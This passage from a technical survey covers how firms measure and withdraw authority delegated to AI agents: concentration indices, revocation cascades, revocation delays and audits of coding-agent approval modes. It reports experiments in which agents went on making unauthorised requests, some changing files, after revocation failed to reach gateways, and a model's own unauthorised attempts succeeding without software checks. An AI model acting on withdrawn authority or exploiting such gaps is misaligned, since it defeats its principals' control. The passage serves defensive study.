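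Measures calculated per account can also understate concentration when one owner controls several accounts. Suppose ten delegates each cast 10% of the votes. The HHI is 0.10 and the Nakamoto coefficient is 6. If one company runs six of them, the true figures are 0.40 and 1. Fábrega and colleagues point out that someone with 51% of an organisation's tokens can hide their control by spreading the tokens over many addresses.

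Voting-Bloc Entropy groups voters with closely aligned interests and measures how evenly votes are spread across the groups. Nobody can observe interests directly, so in practice they have to be estimated from evidence such as past votes. This can reveal a bloc of accounts even when their owner is unknown. However, independent voters could also look like a bloc if most proposals were uncontroversial, and an owner who knew about the test could make their accounts disagree on unimportant questions.

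Delegates with different owners may still depend on the same software. Srinivasan and Lee calculate a separate coefficient for each essential part of a system and take the lowest. In 2017 most Bitcoin users ran the same program, so the lowest coefficient was 1 however widely the coins were distributed. An auditor could do the same for ten equally powerful AI delegates that come from ten companies but all run on one model. Counting companies gives a coefficient of 6, while counting models gives 1, because one fault in the model could affect all ten delegates. Srinivasan and Lee accept that people will disagree about which parts are essential, and that choice can change the result.

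None of these measures captures influence through information. The ten purchasing agents described earlier had equal spending limits, so their HHI would be 0.10, yet the price-comparison service determined 72% of what the firm bought. The measures can also miss influence over votes. Fábrega and colleagues cite interviews in which members of token-based organisations said they voted with influential people to protect their reputations, since everyone could see how they voted. The measures miss this influence because no delegation connects these members to the people they follow.

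An auditor could look for this kind of influence by counting how many agents rely on each source in the graph of information flow. The auditor could also compute betweenness centrality, which Abeltino and colleagues describe as a measure of how often a party lies on the shortest path between two others. A party with a high score could filter or alter what others learn. But the measure depends only on the shape of the network, so an agent that forwards lunch menus could score as highly as one that forwards invoices.

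### Choosing a measure and an alarm threshold

The right measure depends on what the association or firm wants to know:

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| How few parties could force a decision? | Nakamoto coefficient, with the threshold the rules actually use |
| How far do the largest holders dominate the total? | Herfindahl-Hirschman index |
| How unequal are the members of a particular group? | Gini coefficient, with the group stated |
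| Who can change the result under the voting rule? | Banzhaf or Shapley-Shubik index |
| How many votes could reach a member at most? | Nominal weight |
| How many votes reach a member on average when others may vote directly? | Expected voting weight |
| Who could misuse a copied permission? | The smallest groups that can use it, and how many there are |

Several measures of concentration together reveal more than any one alone. Sharma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Future of Algorithmic Organization*, studied 100 token-based organisations using the Gini coefficient, the Nakamoto coefficient and entropy, which measures how evenly votes are spread.

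None of the formulas determines how much concentration is too much. American competition authorities have changed their threshold for the HHI, which they calculate from percentages, so its maximum is 10,000 instead of 1. Under guidelines from 2010, the U.S. Department of Justice treated markets above 2,500 points as highly concentrated. The department's *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* gives the threshold under the 2023 guidelines as 1,800. A market with five equal firms scores 2,000, so the change reclassified it from moderately to highly concentrated.

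The ten-member association scores 4,200, above both lines, but these lines are meant to help officials judge company mergers. A score above them does not show that an association should stop members from trusting e. The lines can also give odd results when used outside merger review. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* describes the whole network it studied as highly concentrated, yet the part with the highest HHI, computing and hardware, would score only 540 points.

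A Nakamoto coefficient of 1 is a more natural alarm, because it means that one member can decide alone. Somebody must still decide whether that is acceptable. The ten members might reasonably let e decide where to hold the annual dinner, but require h's agreement before e can spend the association's savings. A low alarm threshold catches more problems but also interrupts more delegations that members made deliberately. Spreading votes more widely can also create risks. Fábrega and colleagues prove that, in their model, the risk of systematic bribery rises as an organisation becomes more decentralised.

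## Which agents should lose authority when a delegation is withdrawn

If C has more authority than U wants, an obvious remedy is to withdraw one of the delegations that lead to C. The firm then has to decide which other agents should lose authority. This depends on why the principal is withdrawing the delegation and on whether C and D have other sources of authority.

### Three choices in a revocation

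Hagström and colleagues classified revocations in 2001, drawing on methods database designers had already built. *Modelling Delegation and Revocation Schemes in IDP* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues, 2014) explains the classification as three choices with two options each, which makes eight kinds of revocation.

The first choice is whether the revocation spreads to later grants. Suppose U retires A, which has done nothing wrong, and still wants C to compare hotel prices. A local revocation removes A's authority but preserves C's by replacing the edge A → C with U → C. If U removes A for abusing its authority, U will probably prefer a global revocation, which also removes the authority A passed on.

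The second is whether the revocation overrides grants made by others. Suppose A authorises both C and a scheduling agent, E, which also authorises C. A weak revocation removes only A's grant to C, so C keeps its authority through E. A strong revocation also removes E's grant to C, because E's authority comes from A. B's grant to C survives both, since B's authority does not depend on A.

The third is whether the revocation blocks renewal. If A deletes the grants to C, E can authorise C again. A can instead leave the old grants in the records and add a negative authorisation, which makes them inactive. If the revocation is strong, the negative authorisation also cancels any new grant from E. The block lasts until someone removes the negative authorisation, and the old grants then work again.

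Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, found that when these options are combined in a strong, global deletion, the result can depend on timing. Suppose U has authorised both A and C, and A is about to authorise C too. If U revokes A's authority before A makes that grant, C is unaffected. If A makes the grant first, C loses its authority as well, even though U authorised C directly and never meant to revoke that. If agents make grants within milliseconds of one another, the firm could not predict which would happen.

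### Authority that lasts while one path survives

*VERA*, the proposal by Liu and colleagues that keeps an agent authorised while at least one valid path from a root survives, corresponds to a weak, global deletion. If reach(G) is the set of parties that the roots of graph G can reach, withdrawing edge e should remove exactly

reach(G) − reach(G without e).

When a delegation e is withdrawn, an agent should lose its authority if every path to it from a root passes through e. An agent with even one path that avoids e keeps its authority. A computer can find the agents that lose authority by searching the graph twice, once with e and once without it. This took about 2 milliseconds on generated graphs of 2,000 agents.

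In the firm's graph, withdrawing A → C takes authority from no one, because C and D still have a path through B. Withdrawing U → A takes authority only from A. Withdrawing both A → C and B → C takes authority from C and D.

As with cycles, the software has to run the search separately for each permission. If A let C book hotels and B let C check invoices, withdrawing A → C should end C's right to book hotels, even though another path still leads from U to C. The withdrawal leaves every agent's authority intact only if A and B gave C the same right, such as the right to order payments from D.

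PostgreSQL, a widely used database, already works this way. According to the manual for its *REVOKE* command, if A and B have both granted C the same privilege, A can revoke its own grant but not B's, so C keeps the privilege. If C has no other source and has passed the privilege to D, the database by default refuses A's request. A has to repeat it with CASCADE, which removes D's privilege too. The refusal warns A that D depends on the grant, but it also means that a hurried attempt to shut out a compromised user can fail.

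### Withdrawals made together

A system has to work out the effect of several withdrawals together, because combining separate answers can miss agents that should lose authority. In the firm's graph, removing only A → C or only B → C disconnects no agents, so combining the two results gives an empty list. But removing both edges disconnects C and D. A system that combined the separate results would let C and D go on spending money after both of C's principals had withdrawn.

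The error comes from checking each withdrawal against the same starting graph, as two servers might do if the requests arrived at the same time. A system that removes A → C, updates the graph and then removes B → C gets the right answer, because the second search finds that C's last path is gone. Removing both edges and then searching once also works.

Liu and colleagues measured how often the error occurs in 200 random graphs of 80 agents. They sampled 39,991 joint withdrawals, each of two to four edges leading into agents with several parents. Combining the separate answers missed at least one agent in about 21% of these withdrawals, and five in the worst case. They chose edges likely to produce the error, so the figure does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. However, a firm may well withdraw several edges into the same agent at once when it closes a project or discovers a stolen key.

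### Cascades that go too far or stop too soon

A simpler method, the tree cascade, removes the receiver of the withdrawn edge and everyone downstream. This is exact if every agent has only one parent, as some proposals for agent credentials, such as the Agent Passport System, assume. If an agent has more than one parent, the method can revoke too much, as when A's withdrawal also stops the work that C does for B.

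A cascade that covers only one organisation's records causes under-revocation. Many existing tools have this limit. For example, an OAuth server revokes the tokens it issued but cannot find a grant that another company's agent made based on one of those tokens.

If D belongs to another company, that company therefore needs evidence that it can check for itself. In *VERA*, the company that runs an agent signs a list of all the incoming delegations that the agent has accepted, and a delegation is not valid until it appears on the list. Anyone who announces the effect of a withdrawal has to supply two kinds of evidence:

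- For each agent that keeps its authority, the announcement includes an unbroken path of signed edges from a root.
- For each agent that loses its authority, the announcement includes the agent's signed list. Any edge on it that nobody has withdrawn must come from another agent that is also losing its authority.

If no valid edge enters the group of losing agents from outside, no path from a root can reach them.

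Suppose someone who wants to shut C down announces that A's withdrawal has cut it off, without mentioning B → C. C's signed list includes B's grant, so D's company can detect the omission. Liu and colleagues' prototype rejected all 40 forgeries of this kind. A separate signed roster of all authorised agents prevents anyone from leaving an agent out of both groups.

The evidence is about two-thirds the size of the full signed graph, so the companies still disclose a good deal to each other. Checking it took about half a second for 2,000 agents, mostly because of the signatures. The method also relies on each company to sign honest lists. If C's company signed one list with B's grant and another without it, the method in *VERA* could not determine which was right.

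### Tests on agent workflows

Liu and colleagues ran each of 25 combinations of LangGraph workflow and input 20 times and converted the 500 traces into signed delegations. At least one agent had several parents in 13 of the 25 combinations, and agents from different organisations shared a delegate in 8.

*VERA* preserved the agent's authority in all 320 withdrawals selected because the agent had another valid source of authority. A tree cascade preserved it in none of them. Across a total of 1,960 withdrawals, tree cascades removed exactly the right agents in 35.7% of cases, and cascades within one organisation did so in 49.0%. Cascades within one organisation failed in all 880 cases where an agent in another organisation should have lost authority.

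*VERA* was right in all 1,960 cases, but its own formula defined the right answer. The result shows that the code computes the formula correctly, but does not show that the formula is the best policy. The 20 runs of each combination repeated the same deterministic workflow, so the evidence comes from only 25 distinct cases. With those 25 cases weighted equally, tree cascades remove too many agents for 47% of edges (95% confidence interval 29% to 65%).

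These workloads were controlled, so Liu and colleagues also extracted 47 workflow graphs from 28 public LangGraph applications written by other people. Of the 47 graphs, 31 contained an agent or step with several parents, and 29 contained cycles. *VERA*'s model does not allow cycles, so they tested only the other 18 graphs, where tree cascades gave the wrong answer for 54.9% of edges. But an arrow in a workflow graph means that one step can follow another, and the first step may not have granted the second any authority. The graphs therefore show that shared steps are common, but not how often agents have several principals.

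None of these tests covered how quickly news of a withdrawal reaches the agents.

### Why a list of current permissions is not enough

To apply *VERA*'s rule, a system has to keep the individual grants. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two graphs that look the same if the system records only who can reach whom. In the first, U authorises A and A authorises C. The second adds a direct grant from U to C. In both, U can reach A and C, and A can reach C. If U then withdraws its grant to A, C must stop in the first graph but can continue in the second.

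The number of such hidden differences grows quickly with the number of agents. In the chain U → A → B → C → D, six shortcuts, such as U → C or A → D, could be added without changing who can reach whom. Each may be present or absent, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible graphs. Any shortcut can later determine whether an agent keeps its authority, because somebody may withdraw all the other edges into that agent. With 20 agents below the root, there are at least 2¹⁹⁰ such graphs. Recording which one is correct takes only 190 bits, but a summary that omits those bits cannot support the right decision.

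Choi and colleagues also tested whether language models could make these decisions. They built pairs of cases with the same current permissions and the same later withdrawal, but opposite correct answers. GPT-5.6 answered both cases correctly in 30 of 32 pairs when it had the full history. With only a short extract, it never answered both correctly, and could not have, because the extracts for the two cases were identical.

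In another test, two open-weight models, Qwen and Gemma, kept their own notes as grants and withdrawals arrived. Qwen answered 57 of 96 pairs correctly from its notes, compared with 94 from an exact list of grants. Gemma answered 61 correctly from its notes and 88 from the list. Some notes were missing a grant that another depended on. In other cases, the notes contained enough information for the right answer, but the model still got it wrong.

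A firm should therefore keep the grants in a database and let ordinary software decide who is authorised. When Choi and colleagues let Qwen's decisions take effect directly, all eight of its unauthorised attempts succeeded. In a separate series of runs, Qwen's judgement was no better, but software checked each action against the trusted records first and blocked all eight unauthorised attempts.

### When every parent must approve

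*VERA*'s rule suits A and B if either can assign work to C alone, but not if U requires both to approve every order. The table compares the two policies, assuming the second applies to every agent with more than one parent.

| Edges withdrawn | Agents removed if any path is enough | Agents removed if every parent must approve |
|---|---|---|
| A → C | none | C, D |
| U → A | A | A, C, D |
| C → D | D | D |
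| A → C and B → C | C, D | C, D |
| U → A and B → C | A, C, D | A, C, D |

The last column contains exactly what a tree cascade would remove. A tree cascade revokes too much only when another parent's grant is enough to keep an agent going, and no single grant is enough when every parent must approve. When several grants are withdrawn together, the system can also work out the effect of each one separately and combine the results, because losing any one edge stops everything below it. Using *VERA*'s rule for such a graph would wrongly let C continue with only B's approval.

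Firms may also want rules between these extremes, such as the group delegation that Ibrahim and Li describe, in which a set number of parties must approve. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* handles all these rules by listing the smallest sets of roots that can authorise an agent. Suppose three firms, X, Y and Z, share agent C. If any one of them can authorise it, the sets are {X}, {Y} and {Z}. If all three must agree, the only set is {X, Y, Z}. If any two are enough, the sets are {X, Y}, {X, Z} and {Y, Z}. When X withdraws, the system removes every set containing X, and C can continue only if a set remains.

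Even if C can continue, it may have half-finished work for X. Suppose C needs a grant from only one firm, and X withdraws when C is about to pay X's hotel bill. Y and Z still authorise C, but they may never have agreed to that payment. If C pays anyway, it uses their grants to replace the authority X has withdrawn. The proposal therefore requires a new decision on whether Y or Z authorises this operation. If one does, the system switches the work to that firm's authority and issues a receipt valid only for that operation.

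Choi and colleagues' records use a stricter rule, under which each grant names the one earlier grant it derives from and ends when that grant ends. If C authorised D under A's grant, D's authority ends when A withdraws, even though C still has a grant from B. C has to authorise D again under B's grant before D can continue. This interrupts more work than *VERA* would, but it is always clear whose authority D is using.

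### When to override another principal's grant

If A withdraws because it has no more travel to book, it has no reason to interfere with B. But if A withdraws because an attacker has taken over C, B's grant to C is just as dangerous as A's was. *VERA*'s rule has the same result whatever A's reason. Liu and colleagues accept that revoking everything an agent holds is more appropriate when someone has compromised its key.

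Website certificates provide real examples. A browser trusts a certificate if a chain of signatures connects it to one of a few approved companies, known as certificate authorities. In cross-signing, one authority also signs another's key, which gives the second authority several parents. Hiller, Amann and Hohlfeld (2020), in *The Boon and Bane of Cross-Signing*, examined 225 million certificates, most of them from more than seven years of internet traffic at universities and research networks. They found 16 cases in which cross-signed certificates remained valid after a revocation.

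In 2011 an attacker broke into DigiNotar, a certificate authority, and obtained certificates for Google and other sites. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar. But another authority, Entrust, had signed DigiNotar's key in 2007, and that signature was valid until August 2013. Programs that copied the browser makers' lists of approved authorities, but not their special blocks, could accept DigiNotar's certificates for up to two more years. This was correct under an any-path rule, because one valid path remained. Google's Chrome browser avoided the problem by blocking DigiNotar's key itself, no matter who signed it.

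StartCom's case shows why it can be necessary to block renewal. Several browser makers stopped accepting new certificates from StartCom after its owner, WoSign, broke their rules. In April 2017 a single authority that browsers still trusted, Certinomis, undid this ban by signing a StartCom key, which made StartCom's new certificates valid again for about six months. The practical damage may have been small, since Hiller and colleagues found only 11 affected certificates in their data.

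Banning multiple parents would have prevented both problems but created others. Let's Encrypt, which provides free certificates, relied on another authority's signature for more than five years while it worked to have browsers and operating systems approve its own. Similarly, a firm that allowed C only one principal would have to run a second copy of C or send all of B's work through A.

The power to override needs limits. If A could cancel B's grant at will, a fault in A could stop the firm from paying its suppliers. Cramer and Casini treat the right to override others as a separate permission, which U could keep or give to a security agent. They also argue that an override should block grants rather than delete them. Blocks would lapse when the power to issue them was removed, but if an attacker took over the security agent and deleted every grant in the firm, removing the agent's power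 would not restore them.

Letting many parties issue blocks also makes it harder to work out who is authorised. *Resilient Delegation Revocation with Precedence for Predecessors is NP-Complete* (Cramer, Van Hertum and colleagues) studies a system in which anyone can issue a lasting block, and earlier members of a chain take priority over later ones. Under some previous definitions, a user could get access even though every chain leading to that user included someone who had blocked them. A safer definition prevents this but makes deciding who has access NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast for all large graphs. Limiting the length of chains makes the problem manageable again. The problem is easy if only U can issue blocks, because the software can delete the blocked agents from the graph and search from U as usual.

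When agents have several roots, there may be nobody with authority over all of them. The party that receives a request can then refuse it, as Chrome did. A bank that learns of an attack on D can reject D's key even if every firm's grant to D is still valid.

U will often have to decide before knowing whether C is compromised. Suppose blocking a sound C for a day would cost €200 in late fees, while leaving a compromised C in place would cost €10,000. Blocking is then cheaper on average if the probability p that C is compromised satisfies 10,000p > 200(1 − p), which means p is above about 2%. At that threshold most blocks will be unnecessary, so it matters that U can lift them and restore the grants from A and B without asking either to reissue them.

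## How long withdrawn authority keeps working

If U blocks C at noon, a bank that has not received notice may keep accepting C's requests for seconds, hours or months. *VERA* works out which agents should lose authority, but Liu and colleagues leave sending the notices to a separate system. Some delay is unavoidable because, as Bucci points out, C can send a request before notice of the withdrawal arrives.

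A service can find out about a withdrawal by downloading a list of revoked credentials, by asking the issuer at each use, or by waiting for a notice. It can also accept only credentials that expire quickly, so that a withdrawal takes effect when the issuer refuses to renew them.

### Lists of revoked credentials

To withdraw C's credential, the issuer adds it to a signed list, which each service downloads at intervals. When C makes a request, the service searches its own copy. This is fast, and the issuer does not learn which credentials the service is checking. But a withdrawal has no effect until the next download, and if downloads fail, the service may keep using an old list.

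A revoked web certificate can be refused by one version of a system and still accepted by another. The October 2026 release of Ubuntu, a version of Linux, added a local list of revoked certificates to curl, a program that fetches data from websites. According to Help Net Security's *Ubuntu certificate revocation checks arrive in curl, OpenSSL is next* (2026), the new release refused a revoked certificate that an earlier one had accepted. It updates the list every six hours, but it doesn't check for revocation until the first download finishes.

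The same month, eight certificates belonging to eMudhra, a certificate authority, turned out to have very weak private keys. *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds* (Helme, 2026) describes recovering the keys, one of which was the number 4. Anyone who recovered them could issue a certificate for any website. Firefox and Chrome blocked the certificates within a day, but most other applications kept trusting them until operating systems sent out updates. An agent that contacts suppliers through one of those applications would have stayed at risk longer than a person using either browser.

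### A check at each use

With an online check, the bank asks the issuer whether D's credential is still valid before acting on D's request. The bank finds out about a withdrawal as soon as the issuer records it, but every request takes longer. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes the extra time as acceptable in most cases. The issuer also learns when D uses the credential and at which service.

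If the issuer does not answer, the bank can refuse D's request, but then U's firm cannot pay its suppliers during the outage. If the bank accepts, an attacker who has stolen D's credential can keep using it by blocking the check. Bucci says most systems accept the request, and recommends refusing unless someone has justified an exception, such as emergency access.

Online checks have lost ground on the web. Browsers long treated revocation as advisory, according to *The Past, Present, and Future of the Web's Trust Model*. Let's Encrypt closed its online status service in August 2025, partly because such a service can learn which sites people visit. Verisign, an internet infrastructure company, still makes the case for online checks in CircleID's *Why OCSP Now?*

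A service can save time by reusing a recent answer about whether authority has been withdrawn. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a prototype that checks agents' requests to cloud systems. The prototype checked for withdrawals every five seconds and kept each answer for up to five seconds. After a withdrawal, it took 2.6 seconds on average, and 5.2 at the longest, to refuse all requests. When the researchers cut its connection to the revocation service, it refused requests once its stored answer had expired.

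### Credentials that expire quickly

Suppose D's credential lasts five minutes. Before it expires, D asks the issuer for another, and the issuer refuses if someone has withdrawn D's authority. The bank only has to check the signature and the expiry time. The issuer learns that D is active but not what D is doing. But if the issuer is offline for more than five minutes, D has to stop work even though nobody has revoked anything.

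Web certificates last much longer than this, but their lifetimes are falling. The maximum has been 200 days since March 2026 and will drop to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029, according to TechTarget's *TLS certificate lifetime changes*. The industry body that sets these limits says it is lowering them partly because lists and online checks are unreliable. Ristić (2026), in *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates*, expects site operators to rely on automatic renewal.

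Frequent renewal creates more chances to fail. In a survey by DigiCert, 34% of companies had had an outage because a certificate expired, according to Help Net Security's *Certificate failures can cost firms over $250,000* (2026). DigiCert expects the move to 47 days to require more than eight times as many renewals. It sells certificates and tools for managing them, so it has an interest in drawing attention to the problem.

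### Notices sent to each service

The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets a firm's identity server notify other services of security events. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines the messages, including one that reports that a session has ended. The server sends a signed message to each registered receiver, which acknowledges it, stores it and passes it to the gateways that admit or refuse requests. Receivers can also request messages from the server.

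This avoids a check at every request, but the firm has to keep track of all the receivers. Each one learns of the withdrawal, even if D never used its service. If the connection fails, a receiver gets no messages, just as it would if there were no withdrawals to report.

A revocation notice can also arrive and still have no effect. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, set up two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. They revoked an agent's authority and then sent 225 requests that the gateways should have refused. In each of 30 rounds, they cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored the notice, but its gateways let through all 112 requests assigned to them. Once the researchers restored the link, the gateways refused every request. A second set of machines gave the same results. The researchers chose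 which link to cut and how many requests depended on it, so the result does not show how often such faults occur.

The researchers also tested an agent that chose its own next step. When the withdrawal reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more requests across 20 runs, and all of them failed. When the receivers stored the notice but did not pass it on, the agent made 344 requests, 145 of which changed files or a database. They therefore count a revocation as complete only when every gateway has confirmed it and no forbidden action has taken effect during a set period.

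These measurements of agent credentials come from laboratories, so they do not show how long withdrawn credentials keep working in companies that use agents every day.

### Counting the operations

Suppose D makes two requests a second with a credential that lasts 300 seconds, and news of a withdrawal takes 10 seconds to reach the server that renews it. In the worst case, the server renews the credential just before the news arrives, so D can continue for 310 seconds after the withdrawal:

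operations after withdrawal = rate × (credential lifetime + delivery delay) = 2 × (300 + 10) = 620.

If D renews its credential only when it expires and the withdrawal comes at a random moment, the average is 2 × (150 + 10) = 320. The table gives the worst case for several arrangements at the same rate.

| How the withdrawal takes effect | Longest delay | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| The bank checks every few seconds, as in *Sovereign Execution Broker* | 5.2 seconds | about 10 |
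| A notice reaches the bank | 10 seconds | 20 |
| A 300-second credential expires | 310 seconds | 620 |
| The bank updates its list every six hours | 6 hours after publication | 43,200 |
| A 47-day certificate expires | 47 days | about 8.1 million |

A firm can combine these methods by sending the bank a notice and also using 300-second credentials. D can then normally make 20 more requests, or at most 620 if the notice gets lost.

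The formula counts new requests but not work already under way. MCP and A2A let a client ask for a task to stop, but do not guarantee that it will. In tests for *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, a scheduled action still took effect after either cancellation alone or withdrawal at the source alone. It failed when the service due to carry it out had also blocked the old authority. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* notes that no method can recall information a recipient already has.

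### Tokens narrowed offline

Withdrawals are especially hard to deliver when agents use Macaroon or Biscuit tokens, which a holder can narrow without contacting the issuer. Suppose A gives C a narrower copy of its token, and C gives D an even narrower one. The issuer has no record of either copy. If U withdraws A's authority, D's token still passes the bank's signature check.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, calls this problem "largely unsolved" because there is no clear way to send a revocation down the chain immediately. The issuer could tell every service to reject all tokens derived from A's. That would stop C and D, but it would also stop a hotel agent that had received a separate copy from A. To stop only C and D, someone would have to identify C's copy to every service that might accept it, and perhaps only A and C know that it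 exists.

Short lifetimes avoid this search. Under attenuation, C's and D's copies cannot outlast A's token, so if A's token lasts 300 seconds, the whole chain stops within 300 seconds of its last renewal. Each company could instead check with the one before it, but then the delay grows with the length of the chain. If three companies each check every five minutes, a revocation may take 15 minutes to reach the last one.

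South suggests using Shared Signals and another OpenID protocol, Provider Commands, which lets an identity provider order a service to end a user's session. Because neither guarantees prompt delivery everywhere, South also proposes limiting how many times an agent can use a credential.

Parakhin (2026) calculated the effect of such a limit in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*. If a credential allows 50 uses, D has to request another after the fiftieth, and the server refuses if D has lost its authority. A faster agent reaches the limit sooner but cannot exceed it. In a simulation with 100 requests per time step, a credential that lasted 60 steps allowed 6,000 requests after a withdrawal, while a 50-use limit allowed 50. These totals follow directly from the simulation's settings, so they confirm the arithmetic but do not show how fast real agents work.

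Parakhin's bound assumes that the server knows about the withdrawal. If the news takes 10 seconds to reach the server, D can make 20 requests in the meantime and renew just before it arrives, for a total of 20 + 50 = 70 requests, which is still far below 620.

Use limits help less when agents are slow. In another of Parakhin's simulations, ten slower agents made about 32 unauthorised requests under a 60-use limit and about 30 with time-limited credentials, which happened to be only 20 steps from expiry when authority was withdrawn. Lower limits also require more renewals. Cutting the limit from 50 to 10 means renewing every 10 operations instead of every 50.

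Someone other than D has to keep the count, because an attacker who controls D could falsify it. If two services each count to 50 separately, D gets 100 uses. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* therefore calls for a shared record in which agents reserve uses before acting. An accurate count still does not limit the harm from each use, and one payment could empty the account.

### When the agent changes but the grant stays

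Authority should sometimes end even though nobody has withdrawn it. Under section 3.09 of the Restatement, a human agent's actual authority ends when circumstances have changed and the agent should reasonably conclude from this that the principal would no longer agree to their actions. Wee accepts that this rule does not apply directly to software, but uses it to argue that an AI agent's authority should remain tied to the last mandate the business expressly approved.

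In Wee's example, an agent is allowed to order up to £50,000 of goods at a time from approved suppliers. At first it checks a live register before each order, but an update makes it rely on the approval status stored when each supplier joined. Months later, a supplier fails a background check and comes off the register, but the agent still orders £40,000 of goods from it. Short-lived credentials would not have prevented the order, because the server would have kept renewing them.

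Wee wants businesses to record the agent's purpose, limits, safeguards and expected changes, along with the approved version and the person responsible for reviewing the mandate. Removing the supplier check would need new approval, though a security patch might not. Technical teams often compare each release only with the previous one, so small changes can add up to an agent very different from what the business approved.

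Wee also cites *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cyber security agencies in five countries. The guidance describes an organisation that gave a purchasing agent broad privileges and reviewed them only at deployment. An attacker later exploited those privileges through a low-risk tool. Surapani and colleagues warn that an outside tool provider can expand what an agent can do without the firm changing any code. They recommend fresh approval when an agent gains a tool, when a tool's interface changes, or when the agent starts delegating to sub-agents.

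*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) turns this kind of review into a rule that software can apply. Each grant lists the changes to the agent that leave the grant in force and sets a ceiling on what the agent may do. For example, U could let C update its price-comparison tool but suspend the grant if C switches to another model, even if C stays within its spending limit. Good performance can give C more freedom below the ceiling but cannot raise the ceiling. Zhang and Zhang prove that the ceiling holds if all the agent's actions pass through a monitor that the agent cannot alter and that correctly identifies the actions' effects. The proof does not guarantee that U will list the right changes.

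The list should also cover the agent's task, because an agent that moves from drafting orders to placing them can do more damage even if its model and tools stay the same.

Replacing an agent can also duplicate or revive its authority. If the firm replaces C with two new versions and each inherits C's full remaining budget, they can spend it twice. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes dividing the remaining budget between the new versions and blocking the old one at the same moment. It also proposes treating a version restored from a backup as a new agent. Otherwise, if U revoked C's grant on Tuesday, restoring C from Monday's backup could also restore the grant.

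Apparent authority can also outlast a withdrawal. Under section 3.11 of the Restatement, it continues until an outsider can no longer reasonably think the agent has permission. If U narrows D's authority but keeps the same ordering account open, suppliers may have no reason to suspect a change. Wee recommends that the firm agree in advance with key suppliers on how and how quickly it will notify them of such changes.

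## Audits of who can act alone in AI agent software

Besides limiting how long an agent's authority lasts, a firm can require a second party for every payment an agent makes. Computer security researchers call this separation of duty. David Clark and David Wilson treated it as central to commercial security in their 1987 comparison of commercial and military policies. If a sensitive task needs several people, none of them can commit fraud alone. Their roles don't have to be fixed, so a clerk may prepare some payments and approve others, as long as nobody does both for the same payment.

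Chen and colleagues apply the same idea to copied permissions, for which the Gini coefficient and similar measures do not work. They count how many parties must act together to bring about a particular result.

### Three measures built on outcomes

In the *AuthorityLens* method, a principal is any participant that holds authority, whether a person, an agent or a model that reviews requests. The method starts with a list of outcomes, such as a payment reaching a supplier. Requesting and approving the payment both contribute to that outcome, so they are not listed separately.

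For each outcome, the auditor finds the minimal sufficient coalitions, which are groups that can bring about the outcome but could not if any member left. If C must request a payment and D must approve it, C and D form such a coalition. Adding A would make the group no longer minimal, because the payment would go through without A.

Chen and colleagues derive three measures from these groups:

- System Authority is the number of outcomes that at least one group can bring about, divided by the number on the list.
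- Authority Separation is the size of the smallest group for each possible outcome, averaged over those outcomes.
- Principal Authority measures what one party, p, can do. With n outcomes on the list, it is (1/n) × Σ 1/d(p, x), where d(p, x) is the size of the smallest minimal group for outcome x that includes p. An outcome adds nothing if no such group includes p.

Suppose U's firm lists three outcomes. C can read invoices alone, C and D can pay a supplier together, and nobody can close the bank account. System Authority is 2/3, and Authority Separation is (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. C's Principal Authority is (1 + 1/2 + 0)/3 = 0.5, and D's is (0 + 1/2 + 0)/3, or about 0.17. If the firm then lets C pay the supplier alone, System Authority stays at 2/3, but Authority Separation falls to 1. C's Principal Authority rises to about 0.67, and D's falls to zero.

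Principal Authority uses the smallest group because an agent that can pay alone does not become less dangerous when it gains a second, supervised way to pay. Its scores therefore differ from those of the voting indices. If A can pay alone, while B and C can pay only together, the Shapley-Shubik index gives A 2/3 and the other two 1/6 each, whereas Principal Authority gives A 1 and the others 1/2 each. Principal Authority also suits the firm's shared account better than the Banzhaf index did. Each of the five parties that can empty the account alone scores 1 for that outcome, and would still score 1 if five more parties could do the same.

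Agent software creates and removes agents as it runs, so the available groups keep changing. The method therefore combines the groups from every situation that a product's settings allow. Chen and colleagues prove that an auditor can get exact results from at most k + 1 situations for each outcome, where k is the number of kinds of party. With three kinds and 599 outcomes, that is at most 2,396 situations, however many agents the software creates. For the scores of individual agents, the proof also assumes that agents of the same kind can always take part in groups of the same sizes.

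### Thirteen configurations of three products

Chen and colleagues audited three coding agents, OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source OpenCode, which edit files and run programs on a user's computer. They listed 599 outcomes in 46 categories, from reading a private file to deploying an application. They defined each outcome by its result, regardless of the tool used. For instance, replacing a credential counts only if the new one works and the old one no longer does.

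The researchers examined the source code of specific versions of the products and carried out the operations in test environments with made-up data. They supplied any required approvals themselves, so their results show when approval was necessary but not whether a real reviewer would have given it. They may also have missed some ways of reaching an outcome, in which case more outcomes are possible than they reported, or some need fewer parties.

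The last column of the table gives the Principal Authority of the main assistant, the agent that the user instructs.

| Product and mode | Possible outcomes | One party is enough | Authority Separation | Main assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, user approves | 597 | 318 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex, model approves | 597 | 318 | 1.467 | 0.764 |
| Codex, Full Access | 599 | 599 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
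| OpenCode, Build | 537 | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| OpenCode, Plan | 537 | 537 | 1.000 | 0.896 |
| Gemini, Default | 552 | 79 | 1.857 | 0.527 |
| Gemini, Default with model review | 552 | 11 | 2.837 | 0.338 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit | 552 | 170 | 1.692 | 0.603 |
| Gemini, Auto-edit with model review | 552 | 11 | 2.672 | 0.364 |
| Gemini, Yolo | 552 | 545 | 1.013 | 0.916 |
| Gemini, Yolo with model review | 552 | 11 | 1.993 | 0.468 |
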